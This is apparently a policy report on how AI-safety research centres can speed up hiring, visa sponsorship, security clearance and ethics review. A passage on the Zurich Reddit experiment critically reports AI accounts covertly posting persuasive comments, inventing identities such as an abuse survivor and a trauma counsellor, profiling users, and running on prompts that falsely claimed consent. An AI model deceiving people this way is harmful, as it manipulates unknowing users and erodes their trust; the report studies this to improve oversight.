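In 2026, falling enrolment and rising costs became more prominent causes of cuts. The University of Utah said it could cut up to 855 positions by the following summer (Moody, 2026, *Some Campuses Announced Massive Personnel Cuts in September*). A month later, the University of Oregon was preparing to cut more than 100 jobs because of a $65 million deficit (Moody, 2026, *Latest Job Cuts Impact Both Public and Private Campuses*). Princeton expects financial constraints to last several more years (The EDU Ledger, 2026, *Princeton Confirms Deep Benefit Cuts as Financial Belt-Tightening Widens*).

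Universities have continued to hire. *Colleges made deep staff cuts while adding tenure-track faculty last year* (Unglesbee, 2026) describes a survey by CUPA-HR, an association of university human-resources staff, which found the biggest rise in tenure-track professors since at least 2016, alongside deep cuts to other staff. Some of these professors may have accepted offers before the freezes, since faculty searches take so long. Growth in permanent faculty also does little to help a centre that relies on research fellows and administrators.

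### Ways to avoid a full recruitment

Appointing someone without open competition avoids the weeks of advertising, but most of the other steps remain. The University of Oxford's *Recruitment without advertising* (2024) allows it when a grant names the person, when an existing employee faces redundancy, after some internal reorganisations, and occasionally when an outstanding outsider becomes available. The university still has to grade the post, interview the person and check references. One Oxford department asks for at least four weeks' notice (*Direct Appointment / Recruitment without advertising*).

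Naming the researcher in the grant application is often the most dependable of these routes. The University of Reading's *Recruitment and Selection of Research Staff* requires departments to advertise research posts of a year or more unless the grant names the person. Under the University of Bristol's *Direct appointments*, permanent posts should normally be filled by competition, though being named on a grant may justify an exception. But an outside candidate may have to wait six months for a decision from a funder that rejects four applications in five, so this route works best for researchers the centre already employs.

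A standing pool of candidates can shorten the search. METR keeps expressions of interest and warns people that it may contact them up to a year later. It has also merged several researcher vacancies into one, so people apply only once. A university centre could advertise for "research fellows in AI safety", appoint two people and keep a list of strong runners-up for the next grant. It would need to agree this with human resources beforehand and say so in the advertisement. The list would lose value quickly, since the best people on it are likely to find other jobs.

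Renewing a fixed-term contract avoids the search and the notice period. Universities use these contracts because most grants are temporary, but someone on a two-year contract may start looking for another job after 18 months, just as the research becomes productive. A centre with reserves can reduce this risk by confirming renewals early, but it cannot always promise them. The University of Oxford's *Attracting candidates* tells departments not to suggest in an advertisement that a contract may be renewed unless the grant allows it. British law generally makes employees permanent after four years of successive fixed-term contracts, unless the employer can justify another one.

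Visiting posts and secondments can bring in people for a few months. A visitor usually keeps a salary from elsewhere, so the centre does not have to create a job. But University of Oxford managers, for example, cannot call someone a visitor or volunteer if the work amounts to employment. In a secondment, the home employer lends the person and the centre often reimburses the salary. The two employers have to sign an agreement, but the researcher does not have to resign. A researcher on secondment from an AI company might know its models well, but would have a conflict of interest when testing them.

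For the study of AI agents, the centre could name an existing fellow in the grant application and recruit the second researcher openly. The fellow could begin the project during that recruitment, so a delay in hiring would set the study back much less.

### Fairness, quality and speed

Open competition gives a chance to people the director has never met, which is especially important in a field as small as AI safety. The University of Oxford requires most vacancies to appear on its website so that staff at risk of redundancy can apply. Fixed criteria make it harder for a panel to change the requirements to suit a favourite, and they provide a record to refer to if a rejected candidate complains.

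There is good evidence that personal connections affect academic appointments. Spain once chose the members of its academic promotion committees by lottery, which allowed the economists Natalia Zinovyeva and Manuel Bagues to measure the effect. Candidates were much more likely to succeed if the draw put a co-author, colleague or former supervisor on the committee. Research on interviews also supports fixed criteria, since interviews in which every candidate answers the same questions generally predict job performance better than unstructured ones.

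But neither safeguard needs to take long. A panel can ask everyone the same questions and meet a week after the closing date instead of a month. The University of Oxford warns in its guidance that hurried recruitment can lead to bias, and suggests leaving the decision until the next day if necessary. Waiting adds a day, while most delays come from waiting for approvals and meetings.

*The effect of job offer timing on offer acceptance, performance, and turnover* provides the most direct evidence on speed, using records of 3,012 candidates at one large company. Students and experienced candidates were both more likely to accept offers that came sooner after the interview. The study found no difference in later performance ratings or turnover between people hired after faster and slower offers. Because the company did not set the timing at random, other differences between candidates could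 have affected the results. The study tested only the wait between interview and offer, so it supports making decisions promptly after interviews but does not show whether to cut the advertising period or remove an interview.

*Recruitment isn't an endurance test* (Goff, 2026), published in Times Higher Education, reports a 44% reduction in time to hire after a more ambitious reform at University College London (UCL). The article is partnered content, and Goff, who is UCL's director of talent acquisition, is reporting her own department's results.

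UCL found that its application form often took well over an hour to complete, and cut this to about four minutes for many roles. Goff reports that applications rose by 450%. Recruitment costs fell by 26% in a year. UCL also hired more senior women, disabled people and people from diverse ethnic backgrounds.

Goff does not give the original time to hire, the period compared or the types of staff, so the 44% reduction could be a fall from 90 days to about 50 or from 50 days to 28. If more of the vacancies were for jobs that are easier to fill, the average could fall without any individual recruitment getting faster. The shorter form cannot explain the whole reduction, because it saves each applicant about an hour while recruitment takes weeks. UCL also changed where it advertised and reviewed its other recruitment steps, and Goff does not separate the effects of these changes.

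More applications may also create more work for a panel. If a research post attracted 220 applications instead of 40, one reader spending ten minutes on each would need about 37 hours instead of seven. A centre could keep the short form but ask promising applicants to submit a research plan or take a paid test. Goff says that quality did not decline, but gives no figures for how well the new employees performed. The diversity results suggest that an employer can hire faster without making recruitment less fair, but the wider advertising may have contributed as much to them as the speed did.

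## Sponsoring visas

A researcher who accepts a job in another country usually cannot start until that country's government issues a visa. DavidsonMorris, a British law firm, warns employers not to let anyone start work just because they have applied for one. Getting the visa can therefore add from about six weeks to six months between accepting an offer and starting work.

### What a sponsor takes on

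A university that sponsors a visa vouches to the government for the job and the person. In Britain, it needs a licence from the Home Office, the interior ministry, and assigns each worker a certificate of sponsorship, an electronic record of the job, salary and dates. According to the Home Office's *Points based system sponsor compliance visits*, the university becomes responsible for the worker on the day it assigns the certificate. It must keep records and report changes, such as a researcher never arriving or moving to different duties. The university can lose its licence for a serious breach, and all its other sponsored staff depend on that licence, so human resources has good reason to check details such as a postdoc's job title carefully.

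An American university's duties as a sponsor depend on the visa. For an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, the university must pay at least the usual local wage for the job. If it dismisses the researcher early, it must also offer to pay for the journey home.

### Skilled Worker and Global Talent

The Skilled Worker visa ties the researcher to the sponsoring employer. Applicants have needed upper-intermediate English (level B2) since 8 January 2026, and they must use their certificate of sponsorship within three months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Changes to the Immigration Rules December 2025* (2025). The usual minimum salary rose to £41,700 in July 2025, above the £39,424 starting salary of Oxford's geochemistry postdoc. Postdocs can generally qualify on lower pay, but the government announced further changes to the thresholds in its October 2026 Budget, according to the Electronic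 Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe's 'most pro-business migration system'*.

The Global Talent visa has no minimum salary or language test, and the holder can change jobs without telling the Home Office. The British government's *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader* says most applicants first need an endorsement as a leader or potential leader in their field. Endorsement usually takes two weeks for someone with an eligible job offer, fellowship or grant, and five weeks for someone who needs peer review. A junior postdoc may not be independent enough to qualify through a job offer, but might qualify through a grant from an approved funder. A centre that depends on a private foundation would need to check whether the foundation is approved.

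For a two-year contract, the Skilled Worker route costs £3,414 and Global Talent £2,836, including the health surcharge. The price matters less than the freedom to change jobs under Global Talent, which is valuable to a researcher on a fixed-term contract but also makes it easier for a company to hire them away. In August 2026 the government let more than 100 research businesses host Global Talent researchers (Ingham, 2026, *More than 100 companies added to Global Talent visa host list*).

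British visas are expensive by international standards. The Electronic Immigration Network cites a 2025 report for the Royal Society that put the upfront cost of a five-year Skilled Worker visa at £12,500, eleven times the average of the other countries studied. Universities usually pay less, because most research jobs are exempt from a levy on employers who sponsor workers. Without the levy, a five-year visa would cost about £7,300 at the rates from April 2026.

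### Which AI posts need security clearance

Some foreign researchers also need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), a security clearance that the Foreign Office runs. According to the University of Cambridge, researchers need one only if the scheme covers their visa route, nationality, type of job and research field.

Nationals of 38 countries are exempt, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and all European Union countries. Someone with two nationalities is exempt if either country is on the list, but must hold a valid passport from that country and a British visa linked to it.

 

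The fields listed in the *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* include artificial intelligence, computer science, software engineering and mathematics, but not philosophy, law or politics. The table shows how the rules apply to a Brazilian, whose nationality is not exempt.

| Post at a British university | Visa | Clearance needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc who tests AI agents | Skilled Worker | Yes |
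| The same postdoc | Global Talent | No, the route is outside the scheme |
| Philosopher who writes about the ethics of AI | Skilled Worker | Probably not, if the project has no technical part |
| Policy researcher who also runs experiments on AI models | Skilled Worker | Probably yes |
| Programmer who maintains software and does no doctoral-level research | Skilled Worker | No |

Projects that span several fields cause the most trouble for an existential-risk centre. The University of Oxford's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* tells departments that a researcher has to apply if any part of a project falls in a listed field, even if another field fits the project better.

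According to the Foreign Office's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, an ATAS application is free but takes at least 30 working days, with no fast track, and can take longer from April to August. The university cannot assign a certificate of sponsorship until the clearance arrives. But the candidate can apply without a final employment contract as long as the university has agreed a research statement, so a centre can save weeks by writing the statement before the interviews.

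A researcher needs a new clearance if the project's content or scope changes. Because a new AI model can make a project out of date, the statement should describe the question and methods accurately without tying the work to one model.

### Three American visas

The H-1B visa lasts up to three years at first and usually six in total. Companies compete in an annual lottery for 85,000 places, and the winners normally cannot start before October. In 2000, Congress exempted universities from this cap, along with nonprofits that are affiliated with them or mainly do research. A university can therefore apply in any month, a rare advantage over AI companies.

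The J-1 is an exchange visa that lets research scholars stay for up to five years. The university issues the main form itself, so the immigration service does not have to approve a petition. The visa does not suit tenure-track posts, and some holders have to spend two years in their home country before moving to an H-1B. Scholars who end a J-1 research stay also have to wait two years before starting another.

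The O-1 visa is for people of extraordinary ability. A scientist who hasn't won a major international prize has to meet at least three of eight criteria, such as having influential publications or judging other people's work. A well-cited AI researcher might qualify, but someone who has just finished a doctorate often won't.

| Route | Main fees | Official processing time |
|---|---|---|
| UK Skilled Worker | £819 for up to three years, plus £525 for the certificate (April 2026) and £1,035 a year for health care | Usually 3 weeks from abroad |
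| UK Global Talent | £766, plus £1,035 a year for health care (June 2026) | 2 or 5 weeks for endorsement, then usually 3 weeks from abroad |
| US H-1B, nonprofit university | $960 for the petition and $205 for the visa (March 2026) | Varies; 15 business days for an extra $2,965 |
| US O-1, nonprofit university | $530 for the petition and $205 for the visa (March 2026) | Varies; 15 business days for an extra $2,965 |
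| US J-1 | $220 for registration and $185 for the visa (March 2026) | No petition; embassy waits vary |

The Skilled Worker fees come from NHS Employers' *Increases to visa fees announced* (2026). UK Visas and Immigration's regularly updated *UK visa fees* (2014) now includes a table dated 8 October 2026, so a centre should check it before budgeting. The American times exclude the wait for an embassy interview.

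### The $100,000 payment

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker from abroad. The order made no general exception for universities. According to *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (Pavithran, 2026), it did not usually apply to people already in the United States on student visas or to standard renewals. The government could also waive the payment in the national interest.

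Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas is lawful. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, in a case that the US Chamber of Commerce brought with the AAU. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee (CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026)). He held that it was a tax Congress had never authorised. In July an appeals court refused to suspend his ruling (Raymond's *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026)). A California judge has also struck down the policies that put the fee into effect, because the agencies broke the rules for making regulations (Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

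Trump nevertheless extended the order for a year in September 2026. At the start of December the order is still formally in force, but the rulings against it block the government from collecting the payment. A higher court could reverse those rulings, so a university that needs an H-1B for someone abroad has a reason to file soon.

The administration has also proposed a permanent fee through ordinary regulation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*). Pavithran reports that the fee would apply to new visas under the annual cap, so universities should not have to pay it.

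Some states restrict H-1B sponsorship by their own public universities. In January 2026 the governor of Texas froze new H-1B petitions by state agencies and public universities until 31 May 2027, unless the state's workforce commission gives permission. Florida's university governors backed a similar pause until 5 January 2027. Neither measure covers private universities or J-1 and O-1 visas.

### One researcher, two universities

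Suppose that on Monday 4 January 2027 a Brazilian computer scientist in São Paulo accepts a two-year post studying AI agents. The table compares the earliest start dates at a British and an American university.

| Route | Steps, in weeks | Total | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Global Talent, fast track | 1 documents + 2 endorsement + 3 visa | 6 | 15 February |
| US J-1 | 1 documents + 2 university form + 4 visa | 7 | 22 February |
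| UK Skilled Worker | 1 documents + 6 ATAS + 3 visa | 10 | 15 March |
| US H-1B, paid priority | 1 documents + 2 wage filing + 3 petition + 4 visa | 10 | 15 March |
| US O-1, paid priority | 6 evidence + 3 petition + 4 visa | 13 | 5 April |
| US H-1B, ordinary speed | 1 documents + 2 wage filing + 17 petition + 4 visa | 24 | 21 June |

The British government times and the American priority times are official. The rest are assumptions, and a long queue at the American consulate could easily add months. Even so, the visa route matters more here than the country.

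Most of these waits can overlap with the researcher's notice period. If the current employer requires three months' notice and the researcher resigns on 4 January, only the ordinary H-1B delays the start. But a careful researcher may wait for the visa before resigning. The Skilled Worker route would then take 23 weeks (10 for the visa and 13 for notice), moving the start to mid-June. A centre can reduce this risk by choosing a route with a predictable outcome and promising to hold the job open.

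### Paying for speed and starting remotely

Paying for priority saves far more time on some routes than on others. In the example, $2,965 brings the H-1B forward by 14 weeks. In Britain, £500 typically buys a visa decision within five working days, which saves about two weeks but does not speed up ATAS. The researcher would save more time by switching to Global Talent.

Global Talent is also the main route open to researchers without a sponsor. Recent graduates of certain leading foreign universities can also use Britain's High Potential Individual visa, but they still need ATAS clearance before they start research in a listed field. The United States has no close equivalent, since even an O-1 needs an employer or agent to file the petition. An American centre might do better to recruit foreign graduates already in the country, who can often start on the work permission available after their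 degree.

Letting a researcher work remotely before arrival can make the university an employer in a second country. It may have to register there, deduct local tax and social-security contributions, and follow local employment law. In some cases the tax authority may decide that the university has a taxable presence there. Calling the researcher a consultant does not remove these obligations if the work amounts to employment.

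A university can pay a specialist company to employ the researcher locally for a few months, but this requires another contract and supplier check. Export-control law may also apply to technology the centre sends abroad. The safest early tasks are probably reading, planning and writing software with invented data.

### Common failures

Many visa problems start with small mistakes. The University of Oxford warns that the details on an ATAS certificate must match those on the certificate of sponsorship, and that errors can delay the visa or lead to refusal. Paying the wrong fee can make a Skilled Worker application invalid, according to DavidsonMorris (2026).

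Some university advice is also out of date. The University of York's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* gives a minimum of two weeks for clearance, while the Foreign Office gives six. A director who planned around York's figure would promise a start date a month too early. For joint projects, the Foreign Office asks for one form listing every institution, but Oxford tells staff that each institution needs a separate application.

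A Skilled Worker in a listed field needs a new ATAS certificate to extend their visa, and Oxford passes on advice to apply at least four months before the current permission expires. If the centre confirms a contract extension only a few weeks before that date, the researcher may have to rush the application or leave.

### What security screening achieves

ATAS exists to stop people from taking knowledge that could help a foreign programme build advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. AI has obvious military uses. An existential-risk centre may also hold unreleased models or results about dangerous abilities, so it has its own reasons to care who sees them.

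The scheme's coverage doesn't fully match this purpose. A Brazilian on a Skilled Worker visa needs clearance to test AI agents, but a Brazilian on a Global Talent visa does not. Nationality is also a crude guide to risk, since citizens of exempt countries can pass on secrets too.

The *Guardian* obtained Foreign Office figures showing 1,104 refusals in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. The scheme's extension to employed researchers in May 2021 may explain part of the rise. Oxford says refusals are rare among its own applicants. The totals do not include a refusal rate or show what the rejected applicants would have done, so they cannot establish how much harm the scheme prevents. They also leave out candidates who took another job during the six-week wait.

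American experience suggests that governments can shorten such checks without abolishing them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that security reviews of visa applicants in sensitive scientific fields took an average of 67 days in a sample from spring 2003. By November 2004, after agencies had added staff and improved how they shared files, the average had fallen to about 15 days.

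## Ethics review and committee approval

The timetable for the study of AI agents allowed eight weeks for ethics review. Many AI projects can skip this step. A researcher who tests a model on a set of questions usually doesn't need approval, but one who asks volunteers to talk to the same model usually does.

### Which AI studies need review

Most American universities follow the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with people. It covers studies in which researchers collect information about living people by interacting with them, and studies of private information that could identify someone. The rule is binding only for research that federal agencies fund or carry out, but many universities apply similar standards to all their research.

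Testing only a model falls outside this definition, but a project can come to meet it without anyone noticing. If the team pays programmers to attempt the same tasks for comparison with the AI, the programmers are probably research participants. Contractors who try to break a model's safeguards may also become participants if the paper analyses their methods.

Private chat data is harder to classify. If an AI company gives a centre a million conversations without the account names, the researchers may still be able to identify some users, because people type their names, employers and illnesses into chatbots. American rules can exempt such a study if the researchers record nothing that identifies anyone. In Britain, data-protection law applies to identifiable conversations whatever the ethics committee decides.

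American ethics boards review research on people in one of three ways. Britain has no single equivalent of the Common Rule outside medicine, so its universities write their own procedures, partly because funders require them. Research on NHS patients normally goes to a separate national system.

| American route | Who decides | Example | Closest British counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Usually a member of the board's staff | Adults agree to a short, harmless chat with a model | A checklist or short form |
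| Expedited | One or more experienced reviewers | A minimal-risk study that records volunteers' voices while they work with an agent | Review by one or two committee members |
| Full | The board, at a meeting | A study that could seriously distress people | Review by the full committee |

Minimal risk means a risk no greater than those of everyday life. An exempt study doesn't have to meet most of the regulation's requirements, but universities usually want someone other than the researcher to confirm the exemption. This confirms that the study fits a legal category, but doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has judged whether it is ethical. The exemption for short, harmless experiments allows deception only if participants agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them.

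Similar persuasion experiments can go through different reviews. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for conspiracy theories, and the ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ruled the work exempt. The volunteers had consented, knew they were talking to an AI and received a correction before they left. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had approval from MIT's committee, a departmental committee at Oxford and a board at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government.

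The Oxford committee and the government board also approved *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), whose first study alone had 8,412 participants, lists approval only from the government board. The number of reviews probably depends more on where the researchers work than on the risk to participants.

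### How long approval takes

Published measurements of ethics review come mostly from medicine. The table draws on *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013), *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects*, *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* and *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*.

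| Research | Typical time to approval | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One quality-improvement study, 14 American boards | Mean of 14 days | Not given |
| Projects in an American genomics network | Median of 32 business days | 11–90 business days |
| Two studies of vulnerable patients | Median of 38.5 days | 0–139 days |
| One brain-injury study, 66 European boards | Median of 114 days | 1–535 days |

Approval for an ordinary user study of AI would probably take closer to the shorter times at the top of the table, because such a study carries less risk than most medical research and often does not need a full committee meeting. The genomics figures slightly understate how long approval takes. They leave out a protocol that still had no approval after seven months and two resubmissions, and the fastest approval followed several years of discussions with the board's leaders.

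Researchers often took longer to apply than the boards took to decide. Patel and colleagues found that the local lead researchers took 45 days on average to submit a study, which the boards then approved in 14. They suggest that unclear definitions and differing readings of the regulations may have caused some of this delay. In the genomics network, teams spent a median of 60 days preparing their first submission, though this included some research design they would have had to do anyway. A centre could start earlier by keeping its last successful application and reusing the parts that still apply.

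### One protocol and many committees

Boards that read the same protocol can disagree about how closely to examine it. In the study by Patel and colleagues, 12 boards used expedited review and two took the project to a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent. For *From "a Fair Game" to "a Form of Covert Research"*, Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick (2018) interviewed British committee members about research on social media and found that their views on risk and consent varied widely, partly with experience.

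Some of this variation is justified because local laws and patients differ. But a volunteer who chats with the same AI model on the same website faces much the same risk whether the researcher works in Ohio or Texas.

Applying to several ethics committees can delay a study. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites one national project's estimate of six to eight months. Since 2020, US rules have required most federally funded studies with several domestic sites to use a single review board.

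The European brain-injury study suggests that a single committee saves time mainly when it replaces local reviews. A single approval for a whole country took a median of 98 days. The median was 189 days where other centres had to do their own extensive reviews after a central approval. Purely local approval took 50 days, but each approval covered one centre, and a study that needs five centres has to wait for the slowest of five boards. About a quarter of the local reviews took longer than 102 days. If five boards each had a 25% chance of being that slow, the chance that at least one would be is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. These figures are rough because only ten centres had purely local review and the countries differed in other ways.

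Researchers can reduce the work by getting approval at one university and asking the others to accept it. Some boards agreed to this for the two protocols in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, and the first approval also helped reduce the changes later boards requested. The disadvantage is that the reviews then happen one after another.

### When the model changes during a study

Anthropic released its Fable model on a Tuesday in June 2026. By that Friday, the American government had suspended foreign nationals' access, which forced the company to take the model offline, as McIntosh recounts in *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*. Access was later restored, but in the meantime a team that had named Fable in its protocol would have had to stop its study or ask permission to use another model.

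Under the Common Rule, researchers need approval before they change a study, unless the change removes an immediate danger to participants. A single reviewer can approve a minor change, but somebody has to decide whether switching to a new model counts as minor. If a study asks office workers to check an agent's work on invented documents, a slightly better agent changes the risk very little. In a persuasion experiment, a better model may be more convincing, which changes the risk to participants. A new supplier might also keep participants' conversations for longer.

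The centre can avoid most amendments by describing a class of models in the protocol. For example, it could ask to use any text-only model from two named suppliers, with the same instructions and the same limits on storing data. Before each switch, staff could read 200 test conversations and send the committee the results. If they found no harmful replies, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1.5%. A study with 500 conversations might still produce seven harmful replies at that rate, so a persuasion experiment would need a larger test than a study of spreadsheet work.

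An umbrella approval covers several studies. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for applicants in its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, allows group approvals for up to four years, even if some of the studies are not yet planned in detail. Researchers have to reapply only if a change turns a "no" on the ethics checklist into a "yes". At MIT, one protocol covered all four of the conspiracy studies, including a repeat of an earlier experiment with an added instruction to be truthful. Umbrella approvals suit centres that run many similar experiments, but they depend on researchers noticing when a change matters and on the checklist covering it.

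Some universities let researchers use an online tool to determine whether a study is exempt. The researcher answers questions about the participants, data and risks, and the software gives an immediate result. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, which ran the surveys of researchers' workload, has tested such a tool. Federal officials advise against letting researchers decide whether their own studies are exempt because of the conflict of interest, but a university could check a random sample of the answers. The tool would save the most time on simple user studies.

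For the study of AI agents, a protocol that names a class of models is probably the best choice, because the change the team is most likely to need is a switch to another model. But if the first 50 volunteers oversee one agent and the last 50 oversee another, the team still cannot easily tell whether a difference in results comes from the agents or the volunteers. The centre can avoid this problem by using a model it can download and run itself, which the developer cannot take away.

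### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where almost four million members can post opinions and invite others to challenge them. Members who change their minds award a "delta" to the person who persuaded them.

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had assessed the plan in April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, and the only one that used chatbots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and, according to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*,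 recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

The recommendations were not legally binding. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers posted them and told nobody until the experiment was over. In their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they nevertheless wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study.

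According to the draft, software assigned each new post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI was given only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first estimated the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third condition used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 possible replies, a model chose one, and a semi-automated account posted it, typically about 15 minutes later.

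Personalisation may not have been part of the plan that the committee saw. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the forum's moderators say the researchers moved from arguments based on values to personalised ones without another review. Alpert and Adams (2025) repeat this as fact in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, but confirming it would require the original plan. The committee also could not have assessed the models the researchers used, because GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B all came out after its review in April 2024.

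The instructions to the models were a more serious problem. One prompt falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. Another told the model not to lie about facts but allowed it to "make up a persona". Trott points out this contradiction in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*. The accounts posed as a male survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

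In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after the moderators released them. In 43%, the AI invented an identity for itself, such as a profession or a personal history. The researchers who posted the comments said that they had checked every one for harmful content, but Trott notes that their registered plan allowed them to check shortly after posting.

The personalised comments received deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. The margins of error for the first two overlap almost completely, so profiling people seems to have added little or nothing. The team also excluded posts that users later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 posts to 478 and makes the success rates hard to interpret.

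The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, who told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. The university at first defended the work. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a reply in which the university called the risks minimal and said that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. It had already given the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit then announced legal demands, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The university promised stricter review, including contacting online communities before experiments.

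It also told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had started the study only after leaving in September 2024. Zurich's data-protection commissioner said she did not yet know whether the university, its faculty or individuals had conducted the research.

### Too little review or the wrong kind

The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so an experiment with consent could not measure the real danger. That is a fair scientific point. In forum posts reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), they also said that malicious users would not ask for consent. But as Trott replies, the difficulty of doing a study ethically does not make it worth doing. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness using recruited testers and posts downloaded from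 the same forum, which gives less realistic results but deceives nobody in the forum.

A longer review in April 2024 would probably not have prevented the experiment. The committee had already noticed two of the main problems, the lack of information for participants and the platform's rules, and the researchers went ahead anyway. The university needed the power to make its conditions binding, a short check of the final design before launch, and a rule that approval lapses when the lead researcher leaves. None of these would slow an ordinary study much.

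The review may also have looked for the wrong kind of harm. Zent, Yong and colleagues (2025) ask whether research that poses minimal risk to individuals can still harm an online community. In this case, arguing with a bot may have taken only a few minutes of a member's time, but the bots gave the whole forum less reason to trust that other members were human. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons (*The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025) that she would have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school before they study its pupils. She would also have required the researchers to tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

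Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. A committee could have learned of the risk by asking for the prompts and 50 sample replies, because the instructions explicitly allowed the AI to invent a persona. For research on AI behaviour, such samples may be more informative than further assurances from the applicants.

The faculty's current guide dates from September 2025, after the experiment. It requires researchers who observe people secretly to get their written consent afterwards, before using the data. Under this rule, the Reddit team would have needed a signature from every person whose data it kept.

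### Stanford's review of harms to society

American ethics boards have limited power over harms to people outside a study. Under the Common Rule, they are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from research. For a study of a persuasive chatbot, a board can consider whether the chatbot might upset a volunteer, but not whether a propagandist could use the published method.

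Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to examine the risks that research projects pose to society. Under the system described in *ESR* (2021), researchers had to complete the review before they could receive money from a major AI grant programme at the university. They wrote a short statement about their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines read the statement and could ask for changes.

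The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. It most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, failure to involve affected people in the research, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. They may have been polite because they might need the panel's approval for another grant, and a changed design does not prove that the panel prevented any harm. The results are still encouraging for a process that requires little paperwork.

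Most funders put less emphasis on risk. The National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation have asked applicants about their projects' impact, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that the wording gives them little incentive to mention negative effects. AI conferences can raise ethical concerns later, when they review papers. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others conditionally. These reviews do not delay the start of research, but they come too late to protect its participants.

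Stanford's approach suits an existential-risk centre because the centre's most dangerous results may affect people who never took part in a study. It could also delay awards by adding a step to their set-up, but a funder can avoid most of that delay by having the panel read the risk statements while other reviewers judge the science.

### Meeting dates and delegated authority

The Zurich committee meets about every two months and wants applications two weeks before each meeting. A finished application waits 2 to 10.5 weeks, a little over six on average, before the committee discusses it. If the committee then wants changes that need another meeting, the researchers wait about two more months.

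Other university committees, such as those that approve new posts, large purchases or access to sensitive data, work in the same way. Suppose a project needs approval from three of them in turn, and each meets monthly with papers due two weeks before. The average wait is about four weeks for each committee, or more than twelve in total, even if each one approves the project at the first meeting.

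High workload and caution can both add to the wait for ethics approval. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses and identified high workload as one factor in approval times. *Ethical committee frameworks and processes used to evaluate humanities research require reform* (Kasstan and Pearson, 2024) reports concerns that British university ethics committees have become more averse to risk.

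Committees have some reason to be cautious. If they approve a harmful study, newspapers may name the university, but hardly anyone notices a useful study that started three months late. Members also worry that if they make an exception, the next applicant will ask for the same treatment. A committee can limit this by recording why it made the exception and when it expires.

Delegated authority lets a chair or a trained officer decide routine cases between meetings. If two of the three committees in the example delegated their decisions and answered within a week, the average total wait would fall from more than twelve weeks to about six. The full committee could still see a list of the decisions at its next meeting and check a few. In American expedited review, a single reviewer can already approve a study, but as a safeguard only the full board can reject it.

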